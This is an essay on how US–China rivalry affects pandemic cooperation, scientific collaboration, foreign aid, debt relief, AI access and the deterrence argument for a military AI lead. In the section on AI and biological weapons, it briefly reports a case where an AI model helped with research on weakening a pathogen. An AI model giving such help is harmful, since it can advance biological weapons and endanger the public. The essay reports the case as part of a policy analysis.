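| Americans in the programme for new outbreaks | 4 | 0 |

One of the lost posts belonged to an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency and left in July 2019, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. The US CDC said it cut the post because of China's "excellent technical capability".

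The CDC cut its staff in China partly because its funding was running out. After the Ebola epidemic, Congress had given the agency about $600 million to strengthen disease control around the world, which ran out in 2019. The agency planned to concentrate on ten countries, and China wasn't one of them. But the White House was also pressing agencies to stop funding programmes in China, according to a US official cited in *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (Taylor, 2020). When the American ambassador defended these programmes, an administration official told him to "get with the program". USAID closed its Beijing office in 2019, saying that it had much less access to Chinese officials and that China's model of development conflicted with American values. Rivalry with China was therefore probably a cause of the cuts, alongside the expiring budget, though nobody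 involved seems to have mentioned AI.

It is much less clear that the missing Americans would have changed the course of the pandemic. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, told Greenberg that they might have provided earlier information. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Taylor that the problem was Chinese censorship, "not that we didn't have CDC people in China". When a doctor in Wuhan raised the alarm, the authorities there accused him of spreading rumours. An American in Beijing might have heard something from worried colleagues a week or two earlier, but even the national government knew little at first about the situation in Wuhan.

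China also shared information faster in 2020 than in 2003, although its relations with the United States were far worse. WHO heard of SARS about three months after the first cases. It heard of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, when its Beijing office spotted a notice on a Wuhan government website, probably four to eight weeks after the virus began to spread. The heads of the US and Chinese disease-control agencies spoke by phone within days, and the virus's genetic sequence was public by 11 January. Seligsohn attributes much of the improvement to the earlier cooperation. But the remaining delays did harm because the virus spread so quickly. Several Chinese laboratories had the sequence more than a week before its release, and officials didn't confirm that the virus was passing between people until 20 January.

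The United States made poor use of what it did learn. An American expert joined WHO's mission to China in February 2020, but the US government apparently did little with the findings on isolating patients early, a failure that better relations with China wouldn't have fixed.

### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

The two governments soon blamed each other. Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. In 2021, just after a WHO mission had returned from China with a plan for further research, Joe Biden gave American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. The agencies disagreed, and the WHO mission's research plan stalled. Seligsohn thinks the American review contributed to the stall by making the search for the origin look like an accusation.

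Seligsohn also wrote, in 2022, that China didn't appear to be hiding information it had, but that judgement has not held up well. In June 2025, WHO's expert group on the virus's origin reported that China still hadn't provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group thought the evidence favoured a jump from animals to people but could not rule out a laboratory accident.

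China has reasons to be secretive that have nothing to do with the United States. Its officials concealed SARS when relations between the two countries were fairly friendly. *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, which compares China's responses to the three diseases, emphasises domestic politics as well as geopolitics. American accusations gave Beijing another excuse to refuse cooperation and made it embarrassing for any Chinese official to agree to it.

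Some contact survived, and the CDC (2022) reported that the two disease-control agencies held technical briefings throughout the pandemic. American staff in Beijing later resumed helping to train Chinese field epidemiologists. Beijing did not include health among the talks it broke off after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, perhaps because too little health cooperation was left to make a useful threat.

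### What the investigations cost science

In August 2018 the director of the NIH wrote to American universities about scientists who hadn't reported foreign funding. About 90 percent of the 214 scientists in disclosed cases from the investigations that followed had links to China, though the investigations covered other countries too. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also pursued university researchers. It ended in February 2022.

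The best estimate of the harm comes from *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), which compared two groups of life scientists at American institutions. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with a colleague in China between 2010 and 2014, and the second was 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. If the investigations did no harm, the output of the two groups should have changed by about the same amount after 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

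The simplest version of the comparison uses changes in the natural logarithm of each group's output between 2015–2018 and 2019–2021. A gap of −0.09 between the groups means a relative fall of roughly 9 percent:

| Measure | No Chinese co-authors | Chinese co-authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Citations, all papers | −0.87 | −0.96 | −0.09 |
| Citations, NIH-funded papers | −0.83 | −1.01 | −0.18 |

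Citations fell steeply in both groups because other scientists had less time to cite the newer papers. After adjusting for earlier productivity, ethnicity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimated a loss of 2.1 percent of biomedical papers and 10.1 percent of their citations. The loss of papers is small, about one every eight years for a scientist who published about six a year, as the average member of the China group did.

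The second number is harder to interpret. Scientists may have turned to less important work, and several of the 12 the researchers interviewed said avoiding Chinese partners had forced them to change topics. But Chinese scientists may also cite American colleagues less once they stop working together, in which case part of the 10 percent would reflect lost readership rather than worse science.

Jia and colleagues point out that the decline began in 2019, before China closed its borders in 2020, so COVID-19, the obvious alternative explanation, can't account for its start. The decline was also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on work with China, and Asian scientists were affected more than others. The investigations are therefore a likely cause, though the data can't fully separate their effect from that of the China Initiative or the general worsening of relations. The full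 effect may be larger, since a project that nobody started in 2019 might not have produced a paper until after the study ended in 2021.

A survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, reported by ABC17 News, found that many had considered leaving the country or giving up on federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports that most Chinese-origin scientists in the United States feel a chilling effect. Frightened people may be more likely to answer such a survey, but behaviour changed too. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD programme, according to Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds*. That could hurt American AI as much as medicine, because Chinese-born researchers make up a large part of the AI workforce.

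*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) finds that joint papers between the United States and China fell as well, starting in 2019, before the pandemic. Closed borders were probably not the main reason, because joint papers between China and Europe fell by less. The number of authors with posts in both the United States and China also dropped. In the life sciences, the share of American papers with a Chinese co-author levelled off in 2019 and then declined, though in 2021 China was still the most common foreign partner.

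### Where AI comes in

The NIH investigated grants for medical research, and the Justice Department pursued chemists and engineers as well as computer scientists. Both campaigns would almost certainly have happened without the race to build better AI. The agencies said they were concerned about undisclosed money and the theft of technology in general.

AI matters more in the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, signed in 1979 as the two countries' first agreement after establishing diplomatic relations. It lapsed in August 2024 because the US government wanted tighter terms. That December, the two governments signed a new version that covers only basic research between government agencies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing, but still allows work on subjects like influenza, earthquakes and the weather.

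The treaty compartmentalises cooperation in a fairly sensible way. American officials could defend an agreement on flu data more easily once it no longer covered AI. However, the agreement doesn't govern universities and companies, which produce most joint research.

Collaboration between US and Chinese researchers on AI has held up surprisingly well. Stanford University's AI Index counted about four times as many US–China AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, although the number grew only 2 percent in 2021. Wired later searched the papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and found that 141 out of 5,290 had authors at institutions in both countries in 2025, compared with 134 out of 4,497 the year before. The share fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. A single conference is a narrow sample, and neither count includes unpublished work, which is where military or commercial secrets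 would be. Even so, if competition in AI were the main thing driving scientists apart, joint work should have declined more in AI than in other fields.

### The case for restrictions

Some of the misconduct the government suspected was real. The NIH found omissions and false statements in grant reports, and at least 54 researchers lost their jobs, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a prominent Harvard chemist, of lying about payments from a Chinese university. A government that pays for research has good reason to ask who else is paying the same scientist. But CSIS also notes that the reporting rules were weakly enforced before 2018 and that some scholars were under pressure to find foreign partners.

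The evidence of spying at universities is much weaker. Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal Science, argued in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the illegal activity the initiative uncovered hardly justified the expense and distress, and that there was very little sign that anyone had passed trade secrets to China. A stronger case of AI espionage came from a company, and investigating biologists' grant forms would not have uncovered it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese firms.

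Biology raises a different worry, because the same experiment can help prevent a disease or make one worse. The State Department has said for several years that Chinese military medical institutes research toxins that could be used in weapons. Restricting joint experiments that make viruses more dangerous could prevent a catastrophe and would affect few scientists, but restrictions on flu surveillance protect few secrets and could delay the warning of the next pandemic.

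China's withholding of outbreak data is probably the best argument for sharing less with Chinese researchers. On this argument, they shouldn't be able to use American databases if Beijing won't share patients' sequences. Restricting access might pressure Beijing to share more, but there is no sign so far that it has. China hasn't released the early COVID-19 records, and American officials who reduced their own staff in Beijing gave up a source of information without getting anything in return.

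The comparison is lopsided because Jia and colleagues could count missing citations, but nobody can count the thefts that fear of prosecution prevented. Still, the government could have enforced disclosure without scaring so many innocent people. Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, largely conceded this in a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*, which said that actions to guard against China had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues. Clear rules about money, military laboratories and a short list of dangerous experiments would probably have provided most of the security with much less harm.

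### WHO and the Pandemic Agreement in 2026

Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In the order, he blamed WHO for its handling of COVID-19 and complained that China paid far less than the United States despite its much larger population. Resentment of China was one motive, but the administration was also leaving the Paris Agreement and cutting foreign aid, and AI played no visible part. Chatham House lists the departure among several that have weakened international institutions. China promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years, which will not make up for the loss of WHO's biggest donor.

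The US withdrawal from WHO may matter most in a crisis. WHO got American experts into China in 1998, 2003 and 2020, when Beijing would have found a purely American team harder to accept. In the next outbreak, the United States will have to ask China directly for access, and it has no right to a place on a WHO mission.

WHO's other members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without the United States. Countries can't yet ratify it because they haven't finished the annex on sharing pathogens. The basic bargain is that a country that finds a dangerous virus hands over samples and sequences quickly, and in return poorer countries get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, manufacturers that take part would offer WHO 20 percent of their production, with at least half of that 20 percent as a donation.

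Governments have found the details much harder to agree on, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system that would use a network of laboratories and binding contracts with companies. The proposals differ over where to keep samples and data, who may see them, and when a company that uses them owes something in return. A session in September produced no consensus, although delegates said their positions were getting closer (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November governments again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

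As at the climate summit in Antalya, the main dispute is between richer and poorer countries, not between Washington and Beijing. American participation might have helped or hurt the agreement. The United States has a large drug industry, so its negotiators would probably have resisted strong obligations on companies. But without the United States, the agreement will have less power over many of the companies most likely to make the next vaccine.

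### AI and biological weapons

The AI rivalry could do more damage in biology than it has so far. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of people misusing its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one case, its model Claude answered because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, which is how some vaccines are made.

Nathan Paxton, a biosecurity specialist, worries more about how governments will interpret each other. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, he argues that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. American leaders talk about keeping China away from a technology that some of them say might end humanity. Beijing could see that as a threat and wonder whether American work on vaccines and dangerous viruses is defensive.

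The security dilemma is especially severe in biology because defensive and offensive research use the same equipment. Paxton doesn't show that Chinese leaders have changed their minds about American intentions, and Beijing was accusing the United States of running sinister biological laboratories well before the current AI race. Still, competition in AI could plausibly undermine pandemic preparedness directly, because a government that suspects another of running a weapons programme is unlikely to send it virus samples.

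Americans and Chinese are at least discussing AI's biological risks unofficially. David Edelman has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security between experts from the two countries. He described it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), where the shared concerns include biological threats and cyberattacks.

Official talks are newer and broader. After the May agreement on AI guardrails, the two governments held their first dialogue within trade negotiations in September. According to China's account of that month's summit, the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and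 competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit later that month, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Washington and Beijing are talking to each other about AI again, although Chatham House had judged that competition between them had stalled talks on governing it. That judgment was a fair description of global negotiations. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) see a selfish reason for Washington to continue, since the talks give it a better idea of China's progress and weaknesses.

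Warnings about biological misuse would be a good early use for the incident channel. If someone in China asked an American model for help with a dangerous virus, the company would have a record of the conversation, but only Chinese police could search the laboratory. To warn Beijing, Washington would have to reveal something about what the model can do and how the company monitors it. It would also have to trust Beijing to investigate properly, which is difficult while China is still withholding records from the last pandemic.

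## What rivalry does to the fight against poverty

Military rivalry could hurt people in poor countries by diverting money from aid, turning aid into a way to win allies, or restricting access to technology. Critics of the arms race mostly talk about the money. Their budget comparisons are accurate but are little help in predicting what would happen if the arms race ended, because governments that save money on weapons rarely spend it on foreign aid.

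### Military spending and aid

SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on armed forces in 2025. Aid from the main donor countries came to $174.3 billion that year, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics.

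| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| World military spending, 2025 | 2,887 |
| US military spending, 2025 | 954 |
| Chinese military spending, 2025 (estimate) | 336 |
| Aid from the main donors, 2025 | 174 |
| US request for military AI and autonomy, fiscal 2027 | 103 |
| US aid, 2025 | 29 |

China isn't one of these donors, and much of what it offers poorer countries is loans on close to commercial terms.

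The American request for AI and autonomy is about three and a half times what the country gave in aid in 2025, but the two figures cover different lengths of time. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the $46 billion for computing and $39.2 billion of the drone money as multi-year investments. Congress may also not fund most of the request.

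A fairer example is the one-year request, reported by DefenseScoop, of close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and data centres. Suppose Congress moved a tenth of that, $3 billion, to childhood vaccination. *The Security We Need* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's report on military spending and development, puts the cost of vaccinating one child at between $45.51 and $129.57. The $3 billion would pay to vaccinate 23 million to 66 million children, between a sixth and a half of all those born worldwide each year.

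In practice the money would probably buy less. WHO and UNICEF counted 14.3 million infants who received no vaccines in 2024. Vaccinating all of them would cost only about $1.9 billion at the higher price. But around half of them lived in countries with wars or other crises, where health workers may be unable to reach a village however much money is available.

The United Nations report also estimates that lifting everyone out of extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $3 a day, would take $230 billion to $280 billion a year in cash transfers. This assumes that the money reaches exactly the right people at no cost. However, the estimate is in "international dollars", which adjust for lower prices in poor countries, while the report compares it with military budgets in ordinary dollars. Because a dollar buys much more food in Malawi than in Ohio, the cost in ordinary dollars could well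 be less than half as large.

### Would the savings go to the poor?

American military spending and aid both fell in 2025, which casts doubt on the assumption behind these comparisons that money the Pentagon doesn't get would go to vaccines or cash transfers. Military spending fell by 7.5 percent, according to SIPRI, and aid fell by 56.9 percent, the largest annual cut by any donor on record.

According to SIPRI, US military spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new money for military assistance to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American spending, so this wasn't a normal peace dividend. The declines in military spending and aid both partly reflect a government that wanted to spend less abroad. Even so, they show that aid doesn't automatically rise when military spending falls.

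The size and timing of the aid cuts also make it very unlikely that military AI caused them. The OECD's figures imply that American aid fell by about $39 billion, more than 20 times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. The much larger AI request came in April 2026, more than a year after Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office. In his order, he said the foreign aid "industry" was out of line with American interests and values. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team then took apart USAID, and in March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83 percent of its programmes. A study in The Lancet projected that the cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if they last and nobody else fills the gap.

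In the argument over USAID, people mostly cited China as a reason to keep the agency. Democrats in Congress warned that Beijing would gain influence wherever the agency withdrew, and Rubio had used similar arguments for aid as a senator. Fear of China wasn't strong enough to save USAID.

In *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term*, published in June, the OECD expects donors to cut aid by another 6.9 percent in 2026. Aid for health is likely to be 29 to 46 percent lower than in 2024, a loss of $5 billion to $8 billion a year. The OECD expects health aid to fall by roughly half in both the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which were fighting Ebola outbreaks when the paper was published. The OECD lists pressure to spend more on defence as one cause of the cuts, alongside strained budgets and a wish to put domestic priorities first.

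Britain is the clearest case of a government cutting aid to pay for defence. In February 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, announced that aid would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. He was worried about Russia and about whether Europe could still rely on American protection, and ending the AI race with China would not have resolved either concern.

Aid has fallen for three years in a row only once before, from 1992 to 1995, just after the Cold War. Western military budgets were shrinking then, and donors could easily have given some of the savings to poorer countries. But they no longer had to compete with Soviet aid. According to the United Nations report, American social spending rose as military spending fell from around 10 percent of the economy during the Cold War to less than 5 percent after 1991. The money went largely to pensions and health care for Americans,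 who, unlike aid recipients abroad, can vote in American elections.

The evidence that military spending displaces social spending is stronger within poorer countries. According to research cited in the United Nations report, a 1 percent rise in military spending goes with a 0.96 percent fall in public health spending in low- and middle-income countries, and a 0.56 percent fall in upper-middle-income ones. These are correlations and may not reflect displacement, since a civil war would both raise the military budget and wreck the health service. The report also charts government budgets and shows that those with a larger share for the military have a smaller share for social spending. That is partly arithmetic, because the shares must add up to 100 percent.

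Still, the finding suggests one way that rivalry with China could hurt the poor even if aid doesn't change. SIPRI found that military spending in South East Asia rose by 15 percent in 2025, with increases of 28 percent in Indonesia and 27 percent in Viet Nam. Both countries have maritime disputes with China, though they also have other reasons to buy weapons. Very little of this spending is on AI so far. If every navy decides it needs cheap autonomous drones, the arms race could divert more money from clinics in Viet Nam than it ever did from American aid.

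### Aid as a way to win allies

Rivalry can also make rich countries more generous, because a poor country's friendship is worth more when somebody else wants it. This effect can be measured at the UN Security Council, where ten members serve two-year terms alongside the five permanent ones. A country's vote becomes valuable when it joins and loses that value on a known date. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared aid to the same countries on and off the council. American aid rose by 59 percent during a country's term and UN aid by 8 percent. The typical developing country got an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in years when the council had especially important decisions. The extra money mostly disappeared when the term ended.

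For a small country, $16 million is a useful sum, but the amount doesn't depend on how many of its people are poor. Such aid also seems to achieve less. *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring, 2018) found that aid did less for economic growth if donors had committed it while the recipient was on the UN Security Council. A government that has traded its vote for aid has already given the donor what it wanted, whether or not it completes the project the aid was meant to fund.

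Cold War aid often had this problem. Western governments kept supporting Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, because he opposed communism, even after an official sent by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in 1982 that his regime was too corrupt for creditors to expect their money back. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, found that aid to African countries was associated with more democracy only after the Cold War, when donors could threaten to withdraw aid without fearing that the Soviet Union would replace them.

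China now gives borrowers an alternative in the same way. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied World Bank loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the bank attached about 15 percent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. That rate can't hold over a wide range, because a ten-point increase would remove four-fifths of the conditions. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

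Fewer conditions may help the poor if a government no longer has to cut food subsidies, but they may lead to more theft if it no longer has to publish its accounts. Isaksson and Kotsadam's *Chinese Aid and Local Corruption* (2018) used surveys of nearly 100,000 people in 29 African countries and found more corruption around active Chinese projects than around sites where China had yet to start work. It found no such effect for World Bank projects. *African Leaders and the Geography of China's Foreign Assistance* (Dreher and colleagues, 2019) found that Chinese money went disproportionately to the regions where countries' current leaders were born.

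But the projects also seem to raise growth. In *Aid, China, and Growth* (2021), Dreher and colleagues estimated that one additional Chinese project raised a country's growth by 0.41 to 1.49 percentage points two years later. They found no sign that Chinese aid made Western aid less effective. Poorer countries have probably been better off with two competing donors than they would have been with one, even if some of the gains went to presidents' home towns.

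Competition with China still brings American money to poor countries, but more as investment than as charity. In 2018 Congress created the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which lends to and invests in projects abroad, largely to compete with China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Congress raised the DFC's limit from $60 billion to $205 billion in December 2025, the year the government closed USAID. The DFC has agreed to lend $553 million for a railway that carries Central African copper and cobalt to the Angolan coast, while a Chinese company is putting about $1.4 billion into a railway from Zambia to the Tanzanian coast. These projects should create jobs and lower the cost of trade, but they will not replace malaria clinics, and districts without minerals or a port are unlikely to get a railway from either country.

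Chinese lending has moved towards strategic goals too. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, reported in *Chasing China* (2025) that upper-middle- and high-income countries received 76 percent of China's overseas lending in 2023, up from 24 percent in 2000. Some of the newer loans helped Chinese companies acquire foreign technology, including semiconductors. This is one of the few cases where competition over technology may be directly diverting money from poor countries, though many of them were also too deep in debt to borrow more.

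Rivalry with Russia has had a much larger effect on where aid goes. The OECD found that its donor countries and the EU's institutions gave Ukraine $44.9 billion in 2025, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries. Some of Ukraine's aid would not have gone to poorer countries otherwise, since $20.4 billion of it came through a loan scheme that relies on income from frozen Russian assets.

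### Debt relief

Debt relief is harder to provide through competition, because the creditors have to act together. Suppose a country owes $5 billion to each of two creditors and can repay only $6 billion. If both write off $2 billion, each gets $3 billion back. But if one writes off $4 billion alone, it gets $1 billion back and the other gets all $5 billion. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other. While they wait, the country can't borrow, and the IMF usually won't lend until the main creditors have promised relief.

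The delay does a lot of harm. About 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on health or education, according to the United Nations.

China is often a poor country's largest government creditor. The United States is usually owed much less, but it has the most votes at the IMF and the World Bank, and American funds hold many of the bonds. In November 2020 the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, agreed on a procedure for handling these debts together, called the Common Framework.

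Zambia was an early test. It defaulted that same month and asked for relief early in 2021, but its government creditors didn't agree on terms until June 2023. They restructured $6.3 billion, of which Zambia owed about $4.1 billion to China. Beijing had wanted the World Bank and other development banks to accept losses too, but Washington opposed this because losses would make it more expensive for the banks to lend to other poor countries. In January 2023 Janet Yellen, the US treasury secretary, called China a "barrier" to solving Zambia's debt problem, and the Chinese embassy in Lusaka replied that Washington should deal with its own debts.

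The quarrel probably made compromise more embarrassing, but it doesn't explain most of the delay. Chinese state banks didn't want to lose money and had little experience of restructuring debts alongside other governments. Zambia's private bondholders, who weren't competing for influence in Africa, took another year to settle. The deal also came only eight months after the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and four months after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

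Relief came faster when the creditors only had to postpone payments. In April 2020, while American and Chinese officials were blaming each other for the pandemic, the G20 agreed to let the poorest countries delay their debt payments. By the end of 2021, 48 countries had postponed $12.9 billion. *Integrating China into Multilateral Debt Relief* (Brautigam and Huang, 2023) calculates that China provided 63 percent of the relief although it held only 30 percent of the debt. Bad relations evidently don't rule out debt relief, but they may make a permanent write-off harder, because each government can suspect that the money it gives up will go to its rival.

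### Access to chips and AI models

Most poorer countries can't build advanced AI. According to Chatham House, they rely on technology from the United States or China, and many would rather secure access to computing power and data than write their own rules for AI. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A dispute between the United States and China could therefore leave many people without access to advanced AI.

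American export controls came close to directly limiting poorer countries' access to AI chips. In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips freely, blocked nearly all sales to China and other adversaries, and capped sales to everyone else. The cap was equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips per country over three years, although a buyer's orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year didn't count toward it. The rule was meant partly to stop China from obtaining chips through other countries. Trump cancelled it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

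Money and electricity limit poor countries' access to AI chips far more than export controls do. The cap would have been a problem for India or Malaysia, which wanted very large data centres, but it would have had little effect on most African countries. At around $30,000 each, the 1,700 exempt chips would cost about $51 million before paying for a building or a power supply. When Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced plans in 2025 for the continent's first "AI factory", it intended to start with about 3,000 chips in South Africa.

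Export controls may hurt poor countries more through the political demands that accompany them. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, in April 2024, American officials had pressed G42 to remove Chinese equipment. The Emirates could afford that. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, built most of Africa's 4G networks, and an African government that had to replace them to qualify for American chips would be paying again for networks it already has. Washington hasn't made replacing Chinese equipment a general condition. Controls also reduce what China can sell abroad, because its manufacturers struggle to produce enough advanced AI chips even for customers at home.

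AI models have become much easier to get, partly because of rivalry. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run without asking the developer. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI adapted Alibaba's Qwen to build Sunflower, a model that works in 31 Ugandan languages, which no large American company was likely to prioritize. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, helped by its free app and its partnerships with Huawei.

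DeepSeek and Alibaba have commercial reasons to give models away, such as attracting developers and selling cloud computing. Beijing also encourages this, and chip restrictions gave Chinese developers more reason to make their models cheap to run. In response, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for open American models, partly because they could become the standard around the world, and OpenAI released two the following month. Trump also ordered officials to help companies sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad, with support from government lenders such as the DFC. A buyer could use a Chinese offer to negotiate a lower American price, much as borrowers have done with the World Bank.

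Competition hasn't prevented all cooperation on poverty either. In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI for sustainable development, China sponsored one on helping poorer countries build AI skills, and each backed the other's. Neither resolution provided any funding, which may be why the two countries agreed so easily.

Access to AI matters to the poor only if the technology helps them, and some early evidence suggests it can. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary-school pupils who used Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-led after-school sessions for six weeks scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than pupils who did not. That is a large effect for such a short programme, but the pupils needed computers, an internet connection and a teacher to supervise. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries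 used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in poorer ones, and the gap had grown over the previous six months.

Poorer countries also have no guarantee that developers will keep releasing free models. A Ugandan non-profit can keep a model it has already downloaded, but Alibaba doesn't release some of its largest models openly, and either government could decide that the best models are too useful to a rival's army to give away.

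## The argument that deterrence requires a lead in military AI

People who want the United States to lead in military AI can accept that rivalry with China damages science, aid and climate talks, and still think a lead is worth having. A war over Taiwan could do far more damage. In *The Tech High Ground*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, expects that it would cause a global economic shock of historic proportions. He thinks preventing such a war should be the American military's top priority.

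The argument for a lead has five premises:

1. China is arming whatever the United States does.
2. AI will affect who wins a war over Taiwan.
3. A visible American lead would deter China from starting one.
4. China would not return American restraint.
5. A lead also gives the United States bargaining power, and time to make AI safe.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued much of this case in its 2021 report. According to VentureBeat, it concluded that the United States could lose its superiority in military technology to China within a decade. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* predicted that advantage in war would come from an armed force's data, algorithms, networks and AI-enabled weapons, and from new ways of fighting with them. Some of the commissioners ran technology companies, including Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, that stood to gain from the spending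 they recommended.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, gave the best-known version of the third premise when she announced the Replicator drone programme in August 2023. She wanted China's leaders to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day". *Venture Capitalists Are Gunning for New Frontiers in Techno-War* (Hartung, 2024) quotes her as wanting this to hold in 2027, 2035, 2049 and beyond, which is a long time to keep a lead in software.

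Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, rely mostly on the fourth premise. Their paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, predicts that China would sign an agreement on AI and then cheat. They want the United States to go as fast as it can. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, is almost as pessimistic about arms control, but thinks China is better placed than the United States to benefit from AI warfare. Ferguson is a technology investor who owns shares in Nvidia and many AI companies.

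Sullivan makes the case for bargaining power. He also calls the idea of a race to a finish line misleading because the contest has no end date.

### Is China arming anyway?

China is preparing for a possible invasion of Taiwan. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) points to civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing troops where there is no port, dozens of hardened air bases and a fast-growing missile force. China would need most of these to take Taiwan by force whether or not the Pentagon had AI.

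China is adding AI to these forces too. International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) reports that Chinese fighter pilots now train with simulated drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside them in combat. The US Air Force is developing the same kind of aircraft. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts identify innovations in the war in Ukraine and how the armed forces turn them into training, purchases and changes in organisation. Chinese officers would still be studying that war even if the United States cancelled its drone programmes.

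China may nevertheless be arming faster because of the United States. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, reports that a few days after Hicks announced Replicator, Chinese state television ran a programme about the Pentagon's plan "against China", with a hologram of Hicks in the studio. Suppose Beijing would build 10,000 drones without an American programme and 15,000 with one. A third of its drones would then be a response to the American programme. Nobody outside the Chinese government has the figures to work out the real share. American restraint almost certainly wouldn't stop the Chinese build-up, but it might slow it.

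### An attacker's calculation

The third premise depends on how an attacker weighs possible gains against possible losses. Suppose an attacker gains 100 if it wins a war, loses 60 if it fails, and gets nothing if it does not attack. If its chance of success is p, attacking is worth 100p − 60(1 − p) on average. That is above zero when p is more than 60/160, or 37.5 percent.

At a 50 percent chance of success, attacking is worth 50 − 30 = 20. If the defender's new weapons cut the chance to 30 percent, attacking is worth 30 − 42 = −12, and a rational attacker stays at home. But better weapons aren't the only way to get this result:

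| Situation | Chance of success | Chance needed for attack to pay | Value of attacking | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 37.5% | 20 | 0 |
| Defender gains better weapons | 30% | 37.5% | −12 | 0 |
| Failure costs 120 instead of 60 | 50% | 54.5% | −10 | 0 |
| Attacker values peace at 25 | 50% | 53.1% | 20 | 25 |

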